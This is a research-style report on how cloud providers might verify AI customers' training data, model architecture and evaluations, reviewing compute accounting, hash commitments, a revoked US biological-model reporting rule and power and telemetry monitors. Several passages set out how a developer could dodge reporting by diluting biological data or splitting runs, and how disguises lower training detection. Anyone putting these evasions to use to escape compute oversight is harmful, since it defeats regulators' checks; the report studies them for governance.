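# How cloud providers could verify the data, architecture and evaluations of AI workloads without seeing customers' code

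## What a cloud provider knows about its customers' AI workloads

Most developers of AI models depend on cloud computing, which means renting computers over a network, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies can afford their own data centres. A company that rents out or operates such chips in large clusters is a compute provider, or provider. Providers include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as younger specialists such as CoreWeave and Crusoe. Some also develop AI models or have close financial ties to a company that does.

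Governments have begun to write rules on how developers may train and release AI models, and a cloud provider can check part of what its customers report. It can tell roughly how much computing a customer uses, and often whether the customer is training a model or serving one to users. Other facts, such as which data went into the model, are inside the customer's files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls confirming such facts "detailed workload verification", where a workload is any computing task that runs on given hardware. But providers promise not to read customers' files, and at least one has built its machines so that its staff cannot.

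### Renting a cluster

A customer first requests a hardware configuration, which specifies the number and type of accelerators (chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs) and the speed of the network between them. The provider's scheduling software picks matching servers. Each server, or node, holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and storage, and a group of linked nodes makes up a cluster. The customer then loads its own code and data. An ordinary processor in each node runs the main program and sends small programs to the accelerators, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices. The provider's management software tracks which customer is using which machine, and for how long, for billing.

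Customers rent either virtual machines or "bare metal". With a virtual machine, the provider keeps a layer of its own software, the hypervisor, between the hardware and the customer's operating system. With bare metal, the customer gets the whole server and is responsible for all the software on it, although the provider still controls the network. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of AI cloud companies, CoreWeave rents out bare metal because nearly all its customers take whole machines, so it doesn't need to divide them. Crusoe and another provider, Nebius, don't divide their machines either, but they use virtual machines to make storage and network isolation easier.

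Heim and colleagues judged that readings from inside the accelerators are difficult to collect on bare metal, where the provider has no hypervisor to collect them with. But bare-metal machines may still run some of the provider's software. CoreWeave, for example, publishes the system images and chip drivers that its nodes start up with.

Cloud providers use "shared responsibility" documents to divide tasks between themselves and their customers. These documents agree that the provider manages the physical infrastructure and the customer manages its own applications, but they differ on the layers between. Under Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company manages the buildings, hardware and control software, the customer manages its workloads, and the two share most of what lies between, including storage and networking. Under NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for cloud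 companies that build on its chips, the provider is responsible for everything from the site's physical security up to the host operating system and the software that schedules jobs, and the customer is responsible for the applications.

CoreWeave operates its storage systems, while customers manage the data in them, and the company limits its employees' access to that data to "critical operations". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a stricter arrangement for servers that use its Nitro system. It says nobody can log in to the host machine or read the memory of a customer's instance, and maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. These limits apply even to employees with the highest privileges. AWS would presumably have to redesign the system before it could inspect a training run on such a server for a regulator.

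### Five kinds of information

Heim and colleagues sorted what a provider might know into five categories, drawing on published privacy policies and datasets and on interviews with providers. They interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 about what those providers measure.

| Information | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
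| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster-level measurements | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, at a cost in performance |
| Node-level measurements | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some did | Partly, at a cost in performance |
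| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings of the training run | No | Unclear |

Providers already collect the first four to bill customers, detect fraud, keep machines healthy and tune their service, so a government that wanted to use them for oversight would mostly be asking for existing records. Some finer measurements would go beyond normal practice. For instance, accelerators can count the operations they perform at each level of numerical precision, which helps to tell AI from scientific computing. Heim and colleagues considered such close monitoring of one customer unusual and thought a provider would have to spell it out in its terms of service.

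Customers' code and data are stored on the provider's disks and processed on its chips, but the provider cannot normally inspect them. Heim and colleagues found two exceptions in the terms of service, maintaining the health of the cluster and legal compulsion, and they rejected a general duty to read customers' files as unacceptable. The other four categories cannot make up for this missing information. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) pointed out that training a model for a socially useful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two runs differ at most in their code and data.

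### Four checks and their feasibility

Heim and colleagues used these five kinds of information to derive four checks that a provider might carry out. The ratings below are their judgements as of 2024.

- Identity verification establishes who the customer is. They rated it likely feasible, given a rigorous process that concentrates on customers who rent computing on a large scale. A year earlier, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had noted that no US rule obliged cloud providers to do this before giving a customer access to advanced AI chips.
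- Workload classification tells which broad kind of task is running, such as training, inference (the use of a finished model) or something other than AI. They rated it likely feasible for large training and inference jobs, though the classifiers that had scored well in research had worked under tidier conditions than a commercial data centre offers.
- Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer's workloads consumed. They rated it feasible, by more than one method.
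- Detailed workload verification confirms specific facts about the code or data. They rated it "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", and added that "confidential computing", a family of hardware security techniques, could change this.

As examples of the last check, they wrote that a provider might have to confirm whether a developer used a particular training dataset, what architecture the model has (its layers and how they connect), or whether the developer ran a particular evaluation, meaning a test of what the model can do or tends to do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed the verification of training data and computing workloads as unsolved problems when it was revised in 2025. The survey also separates verification from assessment. Finding out what data a model learned from is assessment,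 while verification means confirming or refuting a claim someone has already made, such as that the model was trained on a particular dataset.

### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting needs no access to files, and several schemes for checking hidden facts rely on it. The simpler version uses billing records:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use

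Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Heim and colleagues wrote, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 34 percent utilisation, 60,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues cite this same fleet as roughly what a customer would need for 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. For that total, the formula gives about 38,000 chips over the same period and at the same utilisation.

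Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical estimate because it assumes the utilisation. An empirical estimate uses measurements instead. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions they have executed, and the provider can also measure the flow of data to and from memory. If neither measurement is available, the provider can use power consumption, which is less precise because power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

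Both methods give an upper limit on the computation used for any single task. A customer who used 1.6 × 10^26 operations may have trained one large model or several small ones, or may have spent the quarter answering users' questions with a model trained elsewhere. Workload classification can divide the total among these uses. The provider also has to watch the rate of use, because a customer could start training a model with one provider and finish with another, keeping the total at each below the threshold.

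### Provers, verifiers and commitments

Research on checking hidden facts borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover makes a claim about a workload and is usually the customer. The verifier checks the claim and may be the provider, a regulator or an auditor. Shavit assumes that the prover would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A check can therefore deter cheating if it makes a lie likely enough to be caught.

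Suppose a customer says it will train a model on a file of news articles but does not want to show the file to anyone yet. Before training, the customer runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the articles produces a completely different one. The customer publishes the fingerprint. A year later, an auditor asks for the file, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If they match, the file is the same one the customer fingerprinted before training.

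The published hash is a commitment, a value that fixes data in advance without revealing them. However, someone who guesses the file's contents could confirm the guess by hashing them and comparing the two hashes. Adding random characters to the file before hashing, and keeping them secret until the audit, prevents this.

A matching hash does not show that the customer trained on the file. The customer could have committed to the news articles and then trained on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) starts from this problem, since a prover whose real dataset breaks the verifier's rules has a strong incentive to declare a different one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system for auditing the fine-tuning of models. The system compares hashes to establish that nobody has altered the stored records and, in a separate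 step, reruns part of the computation to determine whether the model provider performed it honestly.

Checkpoints help a verifier trace how a dataset produced the finished model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers routinely save them during a run. If the customer commits to each checkpoint as training proceeds, those commitments fix a record of the model's starting point and its later states. The verifier can then check whether training on the declared data leads from one checkpoint to the next. Shavit proposes that the chips themselves log occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, so that the record doesn't depend on the customer. The prover would have to account for these snapshots during an inspection.

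### Three kinds of claim

A prover may want to make one of three claims about a workload: "this was used", "this result was obtained" or "nothing else was used". Evidence for one claim seldom supports another. These categories follow those that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out for agreements between states.

"This was used" is the claim that a model came from the declared data, code and architecture. The claim can be true of a model that breaks the rules, so somebody still has to test the data. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who honestly declares its training data, which turn out to contain prohibited biological sequences.

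The claim "this result was obtained" covers tests such as searching a dataset or evaluating a finished model. The result is of little use on its own. A regulator can learn nothing about the model on sale from a genuine score if the developer evaluated a different model, so the verifier also needs proof of which model was tested.

The claim that "nothing else was used" can apply to one training run or to a whole cluster. For a training run, it means that no further data went in. Methods that rely on sampling and estimation are weak at checking this. Baker and colleagues expect their approach to handle a rule about 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. For a cluster, the claim means that the declared workloads are all the workloads that ran, which compute accounting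 is suited to checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a developer that wants to prove it trained no model above a certain size. The developer accounts for every workload in its data centres, shows that none contributed to such a model, and shows that the operations add up to the data centres' total capacity.

The calculation has to be fairly exact. If the customer with 60,000 chips declares one training run at 34 percent utilisation but the chips ran at 45 percent, the difference over 90 days is about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the reporting threshold in the executive order. To notice this, the verifier must know how efficiently the declared run should have used that cluster, and Baker and colleagues list modelling this among the problems that still need research. A provider's records also don't show what the customer ran on chips rented from someone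 else.

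## A US reporting rule for models trained on biological data

Between October 2023 and January 2025, a US reporting requirement depended partly on whether a model was trained on biological data, which cloud providers normally cannot see. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing powerful AI models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous behaviour.

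Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Heim and colleagues cited this lower threshold as an example of a rule that might call for detailed workload verification. They suggested that providers might one day confirm what developers reported, or offer tools developers could use to prove it. They noted that the government had not specified how anyone would verify the reports.

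President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It is still a good example because its reporting rule combined a low computing threshold with a condition on the training data.

### What "primarily" would require a checker to measure

Biological sequence data are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model can learn from them much as a language model learns from text, and can then predict what a sequence does or propose new ones. The order also commissioned a study of how models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks, with special attention to datasets on pathogens. The provision that set the lower threshold gave no reason for it, but the drafters presumably thought a specialised model could become dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one.

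The same section of the order did not define "primarily". The natural reading is "more than half", but the section did not specify how to measure the data. Suppose a developer has 600 billion tokens (the units in which a model reads its data) of English text and 400 billion tokens of protein sequences.

- Counted in tokens, the sequences make up 40 percent of the dataset.
- Counted in characters, they make up about 14 percent, if an English token averages four characters and a protein token is a single letter.
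- If the developer runs the text through the model once and the sequences three times, 1.2 trillion of the 1.8 trillion tokens in the training run are biological, or 67 percent.

The last figure comes closest to the share of computing used for biology, since the computing needed for training rises with the number of tokens processed. To calculate it, a checker would need the data files, the program that divides them into tokens, and the training code that determines how often each file is used. The checker would also have to decide what counts as biological sequence data. Borderline cases include scientific papers that quote sequences and artificial sequences produced by another model.

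The rule is also hard to apply to models trained in stages. A developer might take a general language model trained with 10^25 operations and continue training it on DNA for another 2 × 10^23. Only about 2 percent of the model's total training would be biological, although the second run would exceed the lower threshold if it counted separately. The order covered "any model that was trained" in the specified way, which suggests counting all of the model's training, but a provider that hosted only the second run would have no record of the first.

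A developer could also avoid reporting by diluting its sequence data with ordinary text. If it used slightly more than 10^23 operations to train on sequences and a little more than that to train on text, the sequences would no longer be the majority. The total would still be far below 10^26, so the developer would not have to report the model, even though the model had learned from the same sequences.

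"Primarily" refers to a share of the data, so a checker could estimate that share from a sample. A random sample of 1,000 equally long passages would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of the true biological share, provided the passages came from the data the developer really used.

### The size of a run of 10^23 operations

At the same 34 percent utilisation as in the earlier example, an H100 performs 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 1.22 × 10^18 per hour. The time needed to reach the biological threshold is therefore:

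10^23 operations ÷ (1.22 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour) ≈ 82,000 chip-hours

A customer with 128 chips would finish in under four weeks. At 20 percent utilisation, the same run would take about six and a half weeks.

A training run at the general threshold of 10^26 operations is much easier to notice than one at the biological threshold of 10^23. In a comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) estimated that the larger run would take 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 percent utilisation and cost at least $350 million. They expected providers to notice it, since fewer than a dozen developers trained on that scale and each needed a huge linked cluster, which they usually had to negotiate with the provider. At their price of $5 per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost about $410,000. They also reported that,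 because chips were scarce, customers usually had to negotiate for more than 512, but 512 chips would be enough to reach the biological threshold in less than a week.

Many ordinary training runs are this large. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about three times as many operations to train. A bank's chatbot, an image generator and a protein model could each use 82,000 chip-hours, and the provider could not tell them apart from their bills.

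Compute accounting is too coarse to detect a run at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. The fleet of 60,000 H100s in the earlier example performs that many operations in about 82 minutes. A 1 percent error in the provider's estimate of the fleet's 90-day total would be about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, enough for about 16 such runs. A developer with a fleet that size could easily hide an undeclared run.

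The provider could instead report every customer who passes 10^23 operations and leave the government to work out which of them are training biological models. Heim and Egan proposed warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. With a threshold of 10^23, the first warning would come after 41,000 chip-hours, so the provider would be watching many customers whose work had nothing to do with biology. It could ask them what they were training, but Heim and Egan cautioned that such answers are hard to verify. They advised the department to rely on measurements that providers already had, because they expected greater intrusions on privacy to antagonize the industry and make US providers less attractive.

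### The Commerce Department's two proposals

The Commerce Department began collecting information from developers in January 2024 through a mandatory survey. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email the bureau every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. It left models trained primarily on biological sequences to "a separate survey".

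The proposed rule relied on developers' own answers. The Defense Production Act, the law it was based on, allows the government to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposal contained no procedure for checking an answer about training data.

The order also dealt with cloud companies, under a different legal authority. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for them, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would have to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. They would also have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used,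 and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same.

The second half of the rule concerned AI training. A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. The report would include:

- the customer's identity and means of payment
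- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- the type of AI chip
- the customer's security practices for model weights, and any serious security incidents in the previous four years

Training data and evaluations were not on the list. The bureau could ask for more information about risks to national security, and the provider would have 15 days to respond. But if the bureau asked about a dataset, the provider would normally have to pass the question on to the customer.

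The rule would apply when a provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction. The proposed definition included being aware that a transaction was highly probable, and the government could infer this awareness if the provider had deliberately avoided the facts. A provider would have difficulty claiming not to know about a cluster it had built for one customer. It is much less clear whether the same standard would require it to investigate a customer's data. The bureau asked for suggestions of "red flags" that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model.

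This rule probably wouldn't have covered biological models anyway. The order's interim test for foreign customers was 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, with no lower threshold for biology. A foreign laboratory could have trained a protein model on 128 chips in a US data centre without the provider having to report it, unless the department had later widened the test.

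Industry criticism focused on the identity checks and the general burden. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effect on privacy and a wide range of businesses. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off US cloud services in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but predicted that the proposed methods would be ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier notice had warned that skilled attackers would evade identity checks.

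*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in text collected in March 2025. By then, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 had removed the instruction to require the training reports. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order, which the revocation left in place.

Export controls were another way to impose similar duties. A January 2025 framework, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, added a red flag for cloud companies that help train certain controlled models for customers with headquarters or parent companies in specified places. The Trump administration set out to revoke and replace the framework. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule on chip exports without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on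 AI chip exports*.

Separate guidance is more relevant to biology. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, exporters of AI training chips may need a licence if they know that a model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in a country under a US arms embargo. The number of chips alone reveals little about a model's potential uses.

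### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most direct rule on training data. Article 53 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. (The Act calls these developers "providers", but this report uses that word for cloud companies.) On request, developers must also give the European Commission's AI Office technical documentation covering the model's data, architecture and test results. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must also evaluate them. The Commission can seek access to a model, including its source code. However, under a recital to the Act, the AI Office should monitor the summaries without checking the data work by work for copyright compliance.

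European Commission guidelines from July 2025 also happen to use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. They apply the figure to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that produces only protein sequences would not normally count as general-purpose.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the training data. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, so a dispute could depend on whether a developer ran an evaluation and what the result was.

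New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers above the same revenue level to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a US state. To confirm that a developer followed its own framework, an auditor will presumably need to establish which evaluations the developer ran, and on which model.

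At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These five measures place the duties on developers and leave any outside checks to public authorities or auditors. None of them makes cloud providers responsible for checking customers' training data or evaluations.

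## Identifying a workload from its power use and telemetry

A provider that had to check its customers' reports could start by measuring how much power the chips draw, how busy they are and how much data passes between them, without opening the customers' files. In 2026, researchers used such measurements to tell training from other work with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. The measurements also reveal something about a model's architecture, but almost nothing about which text the model learned from or whether a batch of prompts was an evaluation, because the chips do nearly the same work whatever the text means.

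### What training looks like from outside

Training repeats the same step, often hundreds of thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of data through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, the chips work out how each weight should change to reduce the errors. A part of the program called the optimiser then adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

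The forward and backward passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which draw a lot of power. During the optimiser update, a chip spends most of its time moving weights in and out of memory, so its power drops briefly. In a cluster, the chips must also exchange their corrections to the weights before the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes large training runs as alternating between high-power computing and low-power communication about once a second.

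Serving users has no fixed rhythm, because new requests join the batch as others finish. The chips process each prompt in a short burst of heavy computing, then generate the answer one token at a time, which depends more on the speed of memory.

A job's scale can also help identify it. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilisation, with regular traffic between the chips and little to the internet.

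### Readings from the chips

Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data transfers through a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, are enough to recognise training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They classified the runs with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

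A classifier that used telemetry to distinguish training from other work was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognised 98.9 percent of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Five seconds of readings gave almost the same accuracy as thirty. Accuracy was less reliable on unfamiliar hardware. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip stayed above 90 percent on another, but classifiers trained on consumer chips often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips. A provider would therefore do best to train its classifier on the chips it rents out.

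Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the customer's work, but taking more detailed measurements can slow it greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that identifies families of inference workloads with Nvidia's profiling tool, which adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a program's running time.

Software on the machine collects the on-chip readings. On bare metal, that software may be the customer's own, so the provider would have to trust what it reports. A regulator may also hesitate to rely on a provider that trains its own models. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some hardware mechanism protects the readings from tampering. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a way to infer whether a chip is busy with a large job without using the manufacturer's readings. The verifier gives the chip timed puzzles and measures delays in its memory.

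### Meters outside the chips

An auditor can also measure power use with its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples per second. The traces covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training.

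Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They tested it only on models that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising how each model behaves. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy barely fell when they sampled 256 times less often, so a much slower instrument might be enough.

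However, every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update. The training traces also all came from the same chip, so Gargiulo and Kulp have not yet shown that the classifier works on other chips. An auditor would also need physical access to the data centre and probably a continuing presence there.

A meter on the power supply to a rack or a whole building would be easier to install, but it would measure the combined power use of many jobs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. They combined a published model of training power with their own model of inference, and added smaller training jobs in the background. The rhythm of a real run's power use drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so they used a method from sonar for tracking a tone whose frequency changes.

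In the simulation, this detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, provided the meter took at least two readings per second. At that rate, a facility that only served users would set off about three false alarms a day if each of the day's 288 five-minute periods counted separately. Kimpson and colleagues note that the detector also responds to any other load with a similar cycle.

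### Comparing declared work with recorded signatures

A verifier can instead record what the permitted work looks like and investigate anything that departs from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of that work alone, so the model needed no examples of training workloads.

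On a separate test day, the monitor watched for short episodes of training hidden among declared inference. It found all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, some only about five seconds long, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but most of that time was idle. Only 28 minutes contained declared inference, which is too little to establish how often the monitor would wrongly flag an honest customer. It raised no alarms in those minutes, but that result is statistically compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour.

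An alarm means that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. It also flagged every window of a run that performed every step of training but discarded each update, so the model learned nothing.

The method depends on good recordings of everything the customer declares. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. When the recordings came from a single session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. One incomplete set of recordings caused a more serious failure. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared inference, so the verifier would have had no sign that it had failed. Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor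 with known training.

The tests used a model with 168 million parameters on one chip. A customer who serves dozens of models would have many more signatures to record, and Kimpson did not measure how much more work this would take.

### Disguised training and false alarms

All four studies also measured how well detection holds up when someone tries to disguise training.

| Study | Training detected without disguise | Training detected under the hardest disguises tested | Cost of the disguises |
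|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, on-chip readings | 98.9% | 43–87% | Some loss of speed |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 94–100% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Training 28–69% slower |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated facility | At least 96% of five-minute periods | As little as 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs over a day | 93–267% more computing for the same result |
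| Kimpson, declared signatures | 100% | At least 99.9% | Not measured |

The last row gives limited reassurance, because Kimpson did not test the kind of disguise that most reduced detection in the other two studies of real chips. The disguises also did not adapt to the monitor. More generally, these figures cover only the disguises researchers thought of trying, and a customer with a lot to gain might find better ones. But a disguise that doubles or triples the computing needed for a large training run could add hundreds of millions of dollars to its cost.

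False alarms would be a problem even if every customer were honest. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag nearly all of the 20 and about 30 of the other 980, so about three in five flags would be wrong. The provider could raise the threshold for a flag, at the risk of missing more training, or watch each job for longer. Watching for longer helps less when a program always resembles training, since the classifier will repeat its mistake.

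Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The later studies report such rates, but only for single chips or simulated facilities.

### Why different datasets look the same

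Suppose two developers each train a language model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. They use the same architecture and batch size, and identical clusters of 512 H100s. One trains on ordinary web text, and the other replaces 1 percent of it, or 20 billion tokens, with virology papers.

Before training, a program turns each text into a series of numbers, one per token, and packs them into blocks of fixed length. A block of virology is exactly as large as a block of recipes. The chips then multiply matrices whose dimensions depend on the architecture and the batch size, and calculate one correction for each weight. They exchange the same number of corrections over the network, and the optimiser adjusts the same 7 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

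6 × (7 × 10^9 weights) × (2 × 10^12 tokens) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

At 34 percent utilisation, both runs take about five and a half days. The formula does not depend on what the tokens mean, and neither do models of energy use. For example, *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) predicts the energy needed to fine-tune a language model from its size, the amount of computing, the memory traffic and how efficiently the work runs in parallel.

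The two power traces would still differ slightly, because the energy a chip uses depends partly on the values it multiplies. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that power use on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, differed by up to 67 percent when the chip multiplied matrices of the same size with different contents. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), that result came from comparing a matrix of fixed values with a matrix of random ones, and another group found changes of nearly 40 percent in similar tests.

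Ordinary training data should not produce contrasts like these, because web text and virology papers pass through the same weights and both produce a wide mixture of values. Even if the virology tokens took 5 percent more power, which seems generous, they would raise the run's average power by only 0.05 percent. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that daily temperature changes alone shift training speed by 1 to 2 percent. A verifier would need to know the honest run's expected power far more precisely than that to notice the virology papers.

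Some architectures leak more information about the data they process. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) found that expert selection in one such model, Mixtral 8x7B, differed between general web text and mathematics problems. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from the experts a model selected. A sufficiently fine measurement can therefore reveal information about the data, but a provider that recovered text this way would be reading the customer's data.

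The general difficulty is that a meter cannot be run backwards. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express a chip's power as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A verifier who sees only the total power can't tell whether a chip using 400 watts for computing is performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second at one trillionth of a joule each, or half as many at twice the energy each. Calculations based on measurements of A100s found that power readings alone could leave room for hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Under further conditions, including being able to re-run the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059 times capacity.

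Telling two equally large datasets apart is even harder than working out how much computing took place, because processing either one takes almost the same number of operations and almost the same energy per operation. A verifier who knew both figures exactly would still not know which dataset the developer had used.

The same goes for the US reporting rule on biological models. Two runs could use the same model and the same number of tokens, with protein sequences making up 40 percent of the tokens in one and 60 percent in the other. Only the second is "primarily" biological, but a power meter would show two ordinary training runs of the same size.

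Measurements can still refute some claims about data. If a customer declares a run on 2 trillion tokens but the chips did only enough work for 1 trillion, the declaration is false. If the totals agree, the customer could have used any dataset of that size.

### Evaluations and ordinary requests

Evaluations raise the same problem. Suppose a developer declares that it tested a model with 1,000 questions about building weapons, each 500 tokens long with a 500-token answer. On the same day, 1,000 users ask the same model for help with essays, in prompts and answers of the same length. The simplest estimator in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) predicts energy use from only the number of parameters and the numbers of input and output tokens, so it would predict the same energy use for both workloads.

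The evaluation would also use little compute. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so running a million tokens through a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations. One H100 could do this in about seven minutes at 34 percent utilisation, or in a little over an hour at a tenth of that speed. On a cluster serving millions of people, the test would not stand out from the other requests.

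Some evaluations have a more distinctive power pattern. A multiple-choice test, for example, may submit all its long questions at once and need only one-token answers. A verifier with good measurements could see whether a workload with that pattern ran at the declared time. The chip's own power readings are too coarse for much of this. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that they average over one second and miss short bursts of token generation. An external probe would be fast enough, but a developer could produce the same pattern with harmless questions. Power measurements also do not show whether the answers were right, or whether the weights belonged to the model on sale or to a fine-tuned copy of the same size.

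### Architecture as a middle case

Architecture is easier to detect, because it determines which matrices the chips multiply, how large they are and in what order. Adding layers or making them wider changes the amount of work in each step and the pattern of memory use. In an early demonstration, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, 2021) used a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics processor's power cable to infer the structure of the network running on the processor.

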